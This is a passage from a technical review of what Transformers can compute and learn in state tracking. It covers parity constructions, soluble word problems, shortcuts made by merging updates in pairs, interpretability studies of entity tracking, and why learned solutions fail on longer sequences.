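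A similar detail, the way a head breaks ties, matters for hard attention, where the head copies from a single position. Earlier work, recounted in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026), found that fixed-precision networks of this kind can handle all aperiodic tasks in one version, but only r-trivial ones if the head breaks ties in favour of the leftmost position. This makes sense, because an overwritable register requires copying from the latest write.

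The network in the third row of the table adds up its attention scores accurately and rounds only the result. It can count, so it can do some things that no finite automaton can, such as checking whether a string has more a's than b's. It can also follow a lift that moves between four floors, as long as the instructions never send it past the top or bottom, because the current floor is the number of ups minus the number of downs. But Yang and colleagues cite a proof that no stack of such counting layers can imitate an overwritable register. A count gives the latest write no more weight than any earlier one. The rounding errors in the previous row avoid this problem, so more accurate arithmetic doesn't always let a network track more.

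Li and Cotterell also trained Transformers to see whether the theory matches practice. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500, with 15 runs per task. The best run got every test string right on each of five r-trivial tasks, but reached 64.8% on a task that depends on the last symbol and 52.1%, about chance, on parity. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reached 100% on all of them. These results fit the theorem closely, but the theorem probably didn't cause the failures, which look like problems of learning rather than expressivity. The networks used 32-bit numbers, and the strings were too short for attention weights to vanish, so better weights might well have existed.

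The exact results for fixed precision leave out position vectors, which real models use. Nowak and colleagues point out that unlimited position information lets a network recognize some patterns that no finite automaton can, independently of its attention.

### Computing parity by counting

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) shows how a two-layer Transformer can compute parity by counting the ones and then testing whether the count is odd.

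Let $k$ be the number of ones in a string of $n$ bits. A head that attends equally to all positions gets the average of the bits, $k/n$. If each position vector includes $i/n$, the feed-forward network can then mark the single position $i$ that is equal to $k$, because

$$\max(k-i+1,\,0) - 2\max(k-i,\,0) + \max(k-i-1,\,0)$$

equals 1 when $i = k$ and 0 for every other position. The network computes the same expression with every term divided by $n$. For the string 1011, $k$ is 3, so the mark goes on position 3.

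The number of ones is odd exactly when the marked position is odd, and whether a given position is odd or even doesn't depend on the bits. The next layer has two heads that average the marks over all positions, one giving more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. If the first head's average is larger, the marked position is odd, so the number of ones is odd too.

The method needs precision that grows with length, because the averages for $k$ ones and for $k+1$ ones differ by only $1/n$. Standard 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/2,048 apart, so beyond 2,048 tokens the network would start to confuse neighbouring counts. For 32-bit numbers the limit is about 16.8 million tokens. Any fixed format becomes too coarse at some length, while precision that grows logarithmically with length is always enough. But 32 bits is enough to count accurately at the input lengths today's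 models handle. The impossibility of parity at fixed precision therefore concerns extremely long inputs, and assuming logarithmic precision often gives a better idea of what a real network could compute.

Chiang and Cholak's construction also requires each position to have $i/n$. In a language model, causal masking hides later tokens, so most positions have no access to the total length $n$. Later constructions avoided this but needed hard attention or other features that make training difficult. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes these obstacles with a four-layer network, two layers more than Chiang and Cholak's. The network uses softmax and causal masking, and its position vectors don't depend on $n$ and grow no faster than a power of $i$.

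Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that no one-layer Transformer can compute parity at every length with a single set of weights, even with unlimited precision. The proof uses sensitivity, the number of input positions at which a single change would alter the output. For parity on $n$ bits, sensitivity is always $n$, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For a one-layer Transformer, the average over all inputs is at most about $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. This doesn't contradict the one-layer construction by Liu and colleagues, which works only up to a given length and needs a wider feed-forward network for longer strings.

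### From parity to every soluble task

Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal extended the counting method to all soluble tasks. They used an idealized network with logarithmic precision and averaging hard attention, in which each head averages equally over the positions tied for the highest score and ignores the rest. Softmax approaches this behavior as the differences between scores become very large.

A Transformer can track an overwritable register with one layer. The attention score at each position is 1 if the token there writes to the register and 0 otherwise, plus a small fraction that increases with position. The latest write therefore has the highest score, and the head copies its value. The fractions must differ across all $n$ positions, which again requires logarithmic precision.

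A counter modulo $p$ takes eight layers. For each possible step size $r$, a head counts how many updates so far have added $r$. Call this number $c_r$. The current value of the counter, if it started at 0, is

$$\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{p-1} r\,c_r\Big) \bmod p = \Big(\sum_{r=1}^{p-1} r\,(c_r \bmod p)\Big) \bmod p .$$

For a counter that wraps at 7, the updates +5, +3, +5 and +5 give $c_5 = 3$ and $c_3 = 1$. The updates add up to 18, so the counter shows 4. The second form of the equation matters because the known method for finding remainders works at position $i$ only for numbers up to $i$. Each $c_r$ is within that limit, but the total may not be. Seven layers find all the remainders in parallel. Feed-forward networks can do the rest because it is a small sum over a fixed number of possibilities.

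To imitate a cascade, the network stacks these blocks. Between blocks, a feed-forward network uses the current token and the states computed so far to look up what the next machine should do. A cascade of $k$ machines, $r$ of which are counters, needs $k + 7r$ layers. By this formula, the three-cup game needs 16 layers and the four-cup game 32, however many swaps there are. Fewer layers would probably suffice, since the formula gives eight layers even for parity.

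The previous section's argument applies to every task that isn't soluble, not just to five cups, because Barrington's construction works for all of them. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, this kind of Transformer can solve a word problem at every length if and only if the problem is soluble.

### What is proved and what is still open

Only the proof that Transformers can't follow anything harder than soluble tasks relies on TC0 ≠ NC1. The constructions for soluble tasks would still work if the two classes turned out to be equal. The limits for fixed precision wouldn't change either, because they come from the arithmetic, so a fixed-precision Transformer without position vectors still couldn't track five cups, or even two, at every length.

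Assuming TC0 ≠ NC1, Transformers with ordinary softmax attention and logarithmic precision can't go beyond soluble tasks. The main open question is whether each soluble task has a single network that solves it at every length. Liu and colleagues showed that for any soluble task and any given length, there is a Transformer that solves it, with a number of layers that doesn't depend on the length. However, the weights change from one length to the next, and the feed-forward networks get wider as sequences get longer. The four-layer parity network of Kozachinskiy and colleagues has one set of weights for all lengths, but it handles only one soluble task.

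One difficulty is that softmax never gives any position a weight of exactly zero. A head that attends mainly to the latest write to a register also gives some weight to every earlier write, and the resulting error could build up over a long sequence or through several layers. Averaging hard attention avoids this by definition. A proof for softmax would have to show that a network can keep these errors small enough at every length, using only logarithmically many bits.

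## How do Transformers get short sequences right without stepping through them?

A Transformer that applied one update per layer would run out of layers after a few dozen updates, yet trained Transformers often give the right state after a hundred. They can do this because some correct methods take far fewer sequential steps than there are updates. Liu and colleagues call these methods shortcuts. These shortcuts give the right state for every sequence up to some length, whereas elsewhere in machine learning the word usually means a rule that works only by coincidence.

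A wide enough network can always save steps by using huge lookup tables, so Liu and colleagues looked for shortcuts whose width grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence length. They found one that works for every finite automaton, and another that needs no extra layers as the sequence grows but works only for soluble tasks.

### Merging updates in pairs

The general shortcut merges neighbouring updates in pairs, like the NC1 circuit for the cup game. It works because composition is associative, which means that we can group the updates however we like as long as we keep them in order. In the cup game, we can work out what swaps 7 and 8 do together before we know which row they will act on. The eight swaps then take three rounds:

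| Round | Combined effect of each block of swaps on ABCDE |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2: BCADE; 3–4: ABDEC; 5–6: BADCE; 7–8: ECBDA |
| 2 | 1–4: BCDEA; 5–8: EDACB |
| 3 | 1–8: AEBDC |

To merge two blocks, we read the later one as a set of instructions. ECBDA means "put the cup from place 5 in place 1, the cup from place 3 in place 2, the cup from place 2 in place 3, leave place 4 alone, and put the cup from place 1 in place 5". Following these instructions on BADCE gives EDACB, the effect of swaps 5 to 8. The seven merges take no less work in total than going through the swaps in order, but they take less time because the merges within a round can happen at once.

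Each intermediate result records what a group of swaps would do to any row. EDACB, for example, records the effect of swaps 5 to 8. It never appears in the game, because those swaps never act on ABCDE, but a network can compute it without waiting for the first four swaps. The same method works when updates are irreversible. With three states, the list [1, 1, 2] can stand for an update that leaves state 1 alone, sends state 2 to state 1 and sends state 3 to state 2. Two such lists can be combined into one that represents both updates in order.

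A language model needs a result at every position, not only the last, so in the construction by Liu and colleagues each position builds its own block. In the first layer, each position merges its update with the one just before it. In the layers after that, it merges its block with the block two positions back, then four, then eight. Position 8 starts with its own swap, EBCDA, and merges it with swap 7 to get ECBDA, then with the block at position 6 to get EDACB, and finally with the block at position 4 to get AEBDC. Position 7's block covers swaps 6–7 after the first layer, 4–7 after the second, and 1–7 after the third.

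Each layer needs two attention heads. One copies the block at the current position, the other copies the earlier block, and the feed-forward network composes them. For $T$ updates, the construction takes $\log_2 T$ layers, rounded up, so 100 updates take 7 layers and a million take 20. The vectors have $2|Q| + 2$ entries for an automaton with $|Q|$ states, so 12 entries are enough to follow one cup through five places.

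To let a layer look back by an exact distance, Liu and colleagues represent positions as points on a circle, so that moving back a fixed number of positions is a rotation by a fixed angle and the same weights work at every position. But with room for 100 updates, the attention scores of neighbouring positions differ by only about 0.0005. To avoid blurring neighbouring blocks together, the layer has to multiply the scores by a factor that grows slightly faster than $T^2$. Both this factor and the angles depend on the maximum length, so a longer maximum requires new weights as well as more layers.

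### Shortcuts with a fixed number of layers

For soluble tasks, the cascades from the previous section let a Transformer use the same number of layers at every sequence length. Liu and colleagues illustrate their version with a car on a circular road that can drive forward or turn round. As in the three-cup game, each distance is added if the number of earlier turns is even and subtracted if it is odd. Suppose the road has 12 stops and the car makes these moves: forward 5, turn, forward 3, forward 4, turn, forward 2. The sum is 5 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the car ends where it started. Their construction for tasks with this structure takes four layers for any number of moves.

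Fixed depth requires more width. To reduce a sum to a stop number, the feed-forward network needs separate units for every total that could occur, which comes to 4,800 units for 12 stops and 100 moves. For soluble automata in general, the width guaranteed to be enough grows extremely fast with the number of states. In practice, a fixed-depth construction can also need more layers than merging in pairs. The construction by Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal from the previous section uses 32 layers for the four-cup game, while merging in pairs handles 100 swaps in 7 layers and would need 32 only for billions of swaps.

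Some tasks have much better shortcuts. One example is tracking the floor of a lift that ignores any instruction to go above the top floor or below the bottom one. The lift has ignored nothing since it was last at either end, so its current floor depends only on which end that was and the ups and downs since then. If the network can also take maximums, two layers are enough for any number of floors.

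Tasks beyond the soluble level, such as the five-cup game, have no fixed-depth shortcut of reasonable width unless TC0 equals NC1, so they probably need more layers for longer sequences. If the model merges updates in pairs, the number of layers it needs grows slowly with sequence length.

### What training finds

In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained networks similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 different automata and sequences of 100 updates. For every automaton, including the one for five cups, the best of twenty runs reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The networks saw at most a million sequences in training, far too few for memorized answers to explain this accuracy. Harder automata needed deeper networks, and training was erratic, with some runs getting worse as they continued.

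These results showed that training can find a shortcut, but not which one it finds. Liu and colleagues inspected the attention of a network trained on the lift task. One head spread its attention evenly over earlier positions, as counting requires, and heads in the fourth layer picked out the latest visits to the top and bottom floors. The parity networks had trained on strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a string of 100 bits almost always had between 35 and 65 ones. Their accuracy dropped on strings with unusual numbers of ones, as we would expect if the network counts the ones and has learned whether a count is odd only for familiar counts. It also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training, while a recurrent network stayed perfect on both tests.

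Three years later, Li and colleagues looked inside networks trained on the word problems for three and five objects. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. They trained it further on 900,000 sequences of 100 rearrangements, with the correct result after each rearrangement as the target.

They used two tests to tell the possible methods apart. In the first, called probing, they trained a simple linear classifier to read the current state from the vectors at a given layer. This shows what information is present, but not whether the network uses it. The second, activation patching, shows what the network uses. They ran the network on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. During one run they overwrote the vectors at the first few positions of one layer with those from the other run, and checked whether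 the final answer changed to match. Each method predicts a different pattern after layer $l$:

| Method | Sequence lengths whose final state a probe can read | Positions to overwrite to change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One update per layer | up to $l$ | the first $l$ |
| Merging in pairs | up to $2^l$ | up to the first $2^l$ |
| Fixed depth | all, once the method has finished | all, once the method has finished |

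The eight-swap example shows where the doubling comes from. After two layers, the block at position 4 contains all the information about swap 1 that position 8 will receive, so overwriting positions 1 to 3 at that point would not change the final answer.

The results of both tests matched merging in pairs. The strongest attention links formed a rough tree that reached further back in each layer, although it had extra links that the textbook method doesn't need. Li and colleagues found no sign of the step-by-step method and no purely fixed-depth method, even for three objects, where a fixed-depth method exists. They caution that a matching pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence for a particular algorithm, so the networks may differ from the idealized version in ways these tests don't detect.

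Some of the networks used a variant of this method. They first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible rows, and then merged to find the right row among those left. In these networks, certain heads in the early layers gave more attention to rearrangements made of an odd number of swaps. For three objects, the most consistent head did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the networks that only merged did so at more than 6%. Overwriting vectors in the middle layers produced answers that were odd when they should have been even, or the reverse, so the network was using this information.

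Changing only the order of the training data could switch which method a network learned. GPT-2 networks split about evenly between the two methods, while Pythia networks usually learned pure merging if they had first trained on text and the parity variant if they had not. Li and colleagues could also steer the outcome by training a network on parity alone beforehand. Networks that learned pure merging were generally more accurate on longer sequences. Those that used parity often kept getting the parity right after they began getting the rows wrong.

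*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why some networks learn parity first. It proves that under idealized training, a simple two-layer network learns a word problem one algebraic component at a time. The network favors the simplest components, and does so more strongly as sequences get longer. For the cup game, the simplest component is parity. The theorem doesn't cover Transformers, so the match is only suggestive.

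The same work shows that merging lets a network be much narrower. A two-layer network has no room for intermediate results, so its width must grow exponentially with the sequence length. For a counter that wraps at 3, the formula gives 1,152 hidden units for eight updates and about 11 million for twenty. Marchetti and colleagues also built deeper networks that avoid this growth by merging neighbours in pairs, but they left open whether training reliably finds such weights. Experiments by Li and colleagues show that it often does for Transformers on sequences of 100 updates.

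Merging may also be useful outside word problems. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) studied Transformers that search for a path between two points in a network. It proposes that each point's vector holds the set of points reachable from that point, and that each layer joins two such sets, so the set can double in size at every layer.

### Following objects and characters in ordinary text

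Li and colleagues left open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language. Later studies suggest that models often use a simpler method, leaving each fact where it appeared in the text and retrieving it when a question makes it relevant.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how the fetching works in Llama-3-70B. The model was given short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and was asked what one of them believes a container holds. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story. At each drink's position, it stores the markers of the character and container that go with that drink. To answer the question, it uses the markers of the character and container in the question to find the marker of the right drink,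 then uses that marker to fetch the word itself. The paper calls each of these retrievals a lookback.

The evidence comes from an experiment with two stories. The right answer was "coffee" in one story, where it was the second drink mentioned, and "tea" in the other, where it was the first. The researchers copied the vector at the last position of the "tea" story into the model's run on the "coffee" story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the vector already contained the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the "coffee" story, because the vector at that stage contained only a pointer to the first drink.

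*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined nine models on ten tasks and found that they look up items by combining position, the associated word, and a direct pointer to the item. Retrieval by position works well for items near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a state that does change. It uses texts about seven boxes with instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", followed by a question about one box. If the model kept a running record of where everything was, a probe at the last position should be able to read the location of every object mentioned. In CodeLlama-13B, it did so less than 30% of the time. A probe for whether an object was in the queried box was right nearly 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.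 If the layers applied the instructions one by one, the box's earlier contents would be readable in earlier layers, but they were not. The model appears to gather everything relevant to the question in parallel once it reaches the question.

This differs from the merging that Li and colleagues found, probably because the tasks differ. Tang and colleagues' instructions name the objects, which they suspect matters, while the cup game's instructions name only places. Because the objects are named, an object's location in their task depends only on the last instruction that mentions it, so the task is aperiodic and a parallel method can be entirely correct.

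However, CodeLlama handles removals crudely. When an instruction removes an object, the model attaches a "removed" tag to the object's name, regardless of which box the instruction mentions. The tag then makes the object a less likely answer for every box. This was harmless in the original test because each object appeared in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted where the method would fail and wrote new examples to check. When a text put a hat in Box 3 and then said to remove the hat from Box 0, CodeLlama wrongly omitted the hat from Box 3's contents in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the tag corrected about two-thirds of CodeLlama's failures. When an object was removed and then put somewhere else, Llama-3.1-70B failed in 1% of cases, compared with 62% for CodeLlama, so larger models may use more than this tag.

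Swapping the contents of two boxes is closer to the cup game. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave Gemma and Llama models texts in which Box R holds a rabbit and Box S a sock, the two boxes swap contents, and a question asks what is in Box R. At the question, the models redirected the search from Box R to Box S and retrieved "sock" from where it first appeared, rather than rewriting the contents of both boxes after the swap. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right, against 34% for random sets of the same size. Only one swap affected the answer in these texts. To follow a chain of swaps, as in the cup game, a model would have to redirect the search many times, each time depending on the last.

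### How far a given number of layers can reach

Merging in pairs for $L$ rounds covers at most $2^L$ updates. A two-layer network that merged the eight swaps this way would output EDACB, the effect of only the last four swaps. A seven-layer network would be right for every sequence of up to 128 updates, but at position 129 its block would leave out the first update. If that update is a random rearrangement of five objects, all 120 final rows are equally likely given the rest, so accuracy falls from 100% at 128 updates to less than 1% at 129.

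Merging three or four blocks at a time would extend the limit to $3^L$ or $4^L$, but would require a wider network. Having the right state at position 128 doesn't remove the limit either because, as Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, shallower layers at later positions can't use a result from a deep layer. The state at position 128 exists only after the seventh layer, so position 129 would need an eighth layer to update it, and position 130 would need a ninth.

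A similar problem can arise in ordinary conversation. In a story about a man who goes fishing and drives to "the bank", Gemma2-9B represents the bank as a river bank only in its deeper layers. The early layers at later words don't have access to that interpretation, so the model may treat the bank as a place with a cash machine.

The networks that Li and colleagues trained failed well before this limit. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, enough to merge 4,096 updates, but its accuracy fell steeply at lengths close to the 100 updates it had trained on. A likely reason is that sequences of 100 updates never require looking back more than 64 positions, so the network was never trained to look back further.

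## Why do learned solutions break on longer sequences?

The Pythia networks had enough layers for much longer sequences than the ones they failed on, so expressivity doesn't explain the failure. Training examples up to some length don't determine what should happen beyond it. Infinitely many functions agree with the cup game on every sequence of up to 100 swaps but differ from it at 101, and training often produces one of them. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this, most of which can be tested.

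### Unfamiliar positions and diluted attention

The simplest explanation is that long inputs contain positions that did not occur in training. Many Transformers learn a separate vector for each position. If no training sequence reaches position 120, the vector for that position keeps its random starting value. Rotary codes, which Llama and many other current models use, instead rotate the queries and keys by angles proportional to their position. The attention score then depends on the distance between two tokens, so looking back 50 places works the same way at every position. But distances longer than any in training still produce unfamiliar combinations of angles. A network can also do without position codes, because causal masking already provides some information about order.

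In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared Transformers that had learned position codes with Transformers that had none. They trained on strings of up to 50 symbols but started each string at a random place in a window of at least 150 positions, so training covered the later codes too. The networks still failed at parity on strings of 101 to 150 symbols, with or without codes. Unfamiliar codes may well cause some failures, but removing them doesn't fix this one. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison by Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues, which included rotary codes and found that networks with no codes did surprisingly well on longer inputs.

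Attention can also become diluted. Suppose a head has to find one relevant token, and training has made that token's weight, before normalization, 1,000 times that of any other. Among 50 tokens it gets 95% of the attention. Among 500 it gets 67%, and among 5,000 only 17%. Training on 50 tokens creates little pressure to make the gap any larger. Theorists often avoid the problem by multiplying the scores inside the exponential by the logarithm of the input length, which standard Transformers don't do. But dilution can't fully explain the failures either, because ordinary Transformers stay accurate on some tasks at ten times their training length.

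### What a network can do by counting

Whether a learned solution works on longer sequences depends largely on whether a network can solve the task by counting. Huang and colleagues made this precise with C-RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a Transformer can do with the same weights at every length. A program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with AND, OR and NOT. In the Transformer, attention does the counting and the feed-forward network does the other operations.

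The lift with four floors is a good example. If it starts on floor 0, this program checks that no instruction has ever sent it past the top or bottom:

| Line of the program | Value at position $i$ |
|---|---|
| $U(i)$ | number of "up" instructions so far |
| $D(i)$ | number of "down" instructions so far |
| $OK(i)$ | true if $D(i) \le U(i)$ and $U(i) \le D(i) + 3$ |
| $B(i)$ | number of positions so far where $OK$ is false |
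| $V(i)$ | true if $B(i) \le 0$ |

While $V(i)$ is true, the lift is on floor $U(i) - D(i)$. Nothing in the program depends on the length of the sequence.

No such program computes parity. On a string of only ones, every count in a program without position codes eventually follows a straight line as the string gets longer. Comparing two straight lines gives an answer that eventually stops changing, and counting the positions where a settled answer is true gives another straight line. So however many lines the program has, none of its answers can alternate forever, as parity must. Codes that mark odd and even positions would solve this string, since the parity of $n$ ones is whether $n$ is odd. But we can put a one at every $m$th position and zeros in between, where $m$ is a multiple of every cycle length in the codes. All the ones then have the same position code, and the same argument applies.

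Huang and colleagues proved that an idealized learner generalizes to longer strings on every C-RASP task, even if the program also uses repeating position codes and looks at nearby tokens. For each length $n$, the learner picks nearly the simplest network that is correct on all strings up to length $n/2$, using a measure of complexity that includes the number of layers and the size of the weights. Because a C-RASP task has a solution of limited complexity, the learner chooses among only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some string, so once the training strings are long enough to include a failure of each one, only correct algorithms remain. The proof doesn't establish how long that is, and real training doesn't cover every string or exactly favor the simplest network.

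The predictions still held up well in ordinary training. Of 17 regular languages from an earlier study, Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to 150 symbols on the 13 languages and failed on the other four. Recognizing one of those four only requires knowing whether the latest write to a register was a "b", ignoring blanks. Another is parity. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) adds that every task Huang and colleagues tested lies in TC0, so circuit classes alone could not have predicted which would succeed.

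Without position codes, C-RASP is exactly as powerful as the fixed-precision Transformers with accurate attention sums described earlier, so it covers every r-trivial task but only some aperiodic ones. Yang and colleagues have since shown that the aperiodic tasks it covers are those that a cascade of bounded counters can simulate, where each counter fails permanently if an instruction takes it past its upper or lower limit. An algorithm can check whether a given automaton meets this condition in time polynomial in the number of operations in its word problem.

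They then trained small GPT-2 networks without position codes on 125 regular languages, again with strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on the languages in C-RASP but collapsed soon after length 50 on the others. For each language, the researchers picked the network size and learning rate that did best on the longest strings, then tried up to 1,000 random starting points until five runs were perfect at the training lengths. The main results come from the best of those runs, so the successes show that training can find solutions that generalize, but not how often it does. This selection makes the failures more convincing, because even the best run didn't generalize.

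A Transformer that learns to track whether an alarm has ever gone off, in sequences of any length, will probably not learn to do the same for a variable that a program overwrites.

### Why training has trouble with parity

Transformers can express parity with logarithmic precision, so something else must explain why training doesn't find a general solution. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the problem to parity's high sensitivity, meaning that flipping any one of the $n$ bits changes the answer.

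1. When one of $n$ bits flips, the output of a head that averages over them changes by only about $1/n$. The network has to turn this into a completely different answer, and it has to do so for every bit.
2. The network can amplify small changes with large weights or with layer normalization, a standard operation that shifts and rescales each vector to a fixed size. If the entries of a vector are almost equal, rescaling divides by a number close to zero and so magnifies tiny differences.
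3. The amplification has to grow with the input. If $B$ is the combined amplification from layer normalization over all layers, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the weights, then for long inputs, roughly,
$$C \cdot \text{average of } B^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n \log n}} .$$
For parity, the right-hand side is about 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000. For finding the first bit, or deciding whether ones outnumber zeros, it shrinks.
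4. Vectors with almost equal entries require the weights to cancel almost exactly. A small random change to the weights ruins the cancellation, and the network stops responding to single bits.

Any weights that compute parity lie in a very narrow minimum of the training error, which gets narrower as inputs get longer. Suppose the right answers are written as +1 and −1. Hahn and Rofin proved that if the model's vectors are wide compared with its number of layers, even an arbitrarily small random change to the weights leads to an expected squared change in the output close to 1 on long enough strings, which is as bad as answering 0 every time. This also explains why learned solutions fail on longer sequences. Training on short strings only needs to get the weights approximately right, and that isn't accurate enough for long strings.

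Their experiments fit the argument. They trained networks on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each length, and measured how much the output changed when they added small random noise to the weights. For parity, the change grew steadily with length. For the first-bit and majority tasks, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. In runs on 25 bits, sensitivity to noise rose sharply just as the network solved the task.

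The proofs cover only Transformers without causal masking, and they describe the landscape of possible weights, not how training moves through it. They also allow a Transformer to succeed at a fixed length, because large attention weights in the later layers make $C$ enormous. The networks that learned to merge updates in pairs over 100 steps probably benefit from this, since their heads must pick out single positions instead of averaging over many.

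Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, strengthened the result for networks whose layer normalization can amplify without limit. They proved that a network with randomly chosen weights has zero probability of computing parity at every length. This is because, for long enough inputs, almost every network has some strings where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged, but flipping a bit always changes parity. In practice, layer normalization includes a small constant to prevent division by zero, and with this constant no fixed set of weights can compute parity with a reliable margin on arbitrarily long strings. Both results also apply to reading the first bit, which Transformers learn easily at moderate lengths, so they can't explain why parity already fails at those lengths.

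Sensitivity doesn't explain every failure either. In a random string of writes and blanks, the state of an overwritable register depends on only a few recent symbols, so its average sensitivity stays small however long the string is. Transformers still failed to generalize on it. Both theories predict the failure on parity, but only C-RASP predicts this one.

### Nothing makes the network reuse one update

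A recurrent network applies the same update function at every swap, so to play the cup game it only has to get 1,200 cases right, one for each combination of a row and a swap. If it gets them all right and stores the row accurately enough, then by induction it will be right after any number of swaps. Training on sequences of 100 swaps covers these cases many times.

A Transformer that tracks state correctly on short sequences isn't guaranteed to do so on longer ones. Each layer has its own weights, so a network that merges updates in pairs has to learn to merge separately in every layer. Training on sequences of 100 updates trains only the first seven merging layers, and what they learn doesn't carry over to the eighth layer needed for 200 updates. Training also doesn't favor weights that would work at length 200 over weights that work only at 100. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this missing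 preference an induction bias.

*Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026) likewise attributes the failure on longer sequences to a missing inductive bias rather than a lack of capacity, and proposes adding a small recurrent component to the Transformer. At each token, this component multiplies a vector $h$ by a matrix $M$ that depends only on that token, so that $h_t = M_{x_t} h_{t-1}$. A token therefore triggers the same update at position 5 as at position 5,000.

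The 2020 study that assembled the 17 languages Huang and colleagues used provides some evidence for this account. It found that LSTMs, which are recurrent, generalized well on all of them, including those where Transformers failed. The missing bias explains why a Transformer's success depends on chance, but it doesn't by itself predict the tasks on which success is likely. C-RASP describes those tasks.

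### How long do the training sequences have to be?

In 2025, researchers worked out what training length is enough to learn tasks that have a counting program, specifically a C-RASP program with one layer of counting or, in some cases, two. For example, a one-layer learner can learn to tell whether a string has more a's than b's from strings whose length is quadratic in the largest constant its programs may use.

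*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proves that, even for two layers, no computable formula can take the size of a program and return a safe training length. A length $N$ is safe if any two programs of that size that agree on all strings up to length $N$ agree on all strings. Such a formula could be used to decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can do.

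The proof uses a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the numbers of each letter in it solve the equation. The program checks a sum by comparing counts. To check that $z = x \cdot y$, the string has $x$ letters of one kind followed by $y$ blocks of $x$ letters each, and the program uses running counts to check the length of every block. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string, just as a program that always answers no would. If we could compute the safe training length $N$, we could therefore test every string up to that length and know whether a solution exists. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for all equations, so the safe training length must grow faster than any formula or algorithm can calculate.

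This is a worst case over all programs of a given size, and most tasks do not resemble encoded equations. But it means that no general procedure can certify that a network of this kind was trained on long enough examples.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues found a bound for Transformers that round all their numbers to a fixed precision, even inside attention, but it is exponential in the size and precision of the network. A simple example shows why the bound can't be much smaller. With 16 bits, a one-layer network can recognize strings with at least 65,536 alarms. On every shorter string it answers no, just like a network that never answers yes.

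*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) examines how many training strings a learner needs and how long they must be. It covers fixed-precision networks without position codes, which can only solve r-trivial tasks. Every string therefore moves along a limited-length chain of states without returning to an earlier state, and a training string is informative if it reaches the end of the chain.

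If the task is to check whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared, a random string of 15 letters contains all of them about once in 335,000 tries, but a random string of 50 letters does so about 60% of the time. A modest increase in length can therefore replace a very large number of extra examples. The theorem guarantees nothing for strings shorter than the chain, however many there are. Once strings are much longer than the chain, extra length stops helping and adding examples is more useful.

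Henry and colleagues trained Transformers on this task and two others, and tested them on strings five times longer than those in training. For the same total number of training tokens, fewer, longer strings often gave better results. More complex tasks needed longer strings and more of them, while the size of the trained network mattered little. The bounds contain constants too large to give a usable number for a real model. They also assume a learner that tries random weights until some fit the training data. Overwritten variables, counters and swaps aren't r-trivial, so most of the state tracking in a program has no comparable guarantee.

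### Sudden failure past a critical length

Accuracy often stays near 100% up to some sequence length and then drops steeply. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2026) offers an explanation for tasks with long outputs by counting the possible prompts and outputs. If a prompt consists of one vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each, there are at most $2^{8192}$ different prompts, which can produce at most $2^{8192}$ different outputs. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token takes 16 bits to specify, so this is also the number of possible 512-token sequences. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible sequences by 65,536, while the number of prompts stays the same. At 520 tokens, at most one sequence in $2^{128}$ is reachable.

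One test of this theory was to freeze pretrained models and search for input vectors that would make a model produce a given text. With one to five vectors, the search almost always succeeded for texts up to a critical length, and the success rate fell quickly beyond it. The critical length grew in proportion to the number of vectors, as predicted, but the basic version of the theory put it about 8 to 20 times too high.

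State tracking is different because its answers are short. The cup game has only 120 possible final rows, so a limit on the number of outputs doesn't restrict it.

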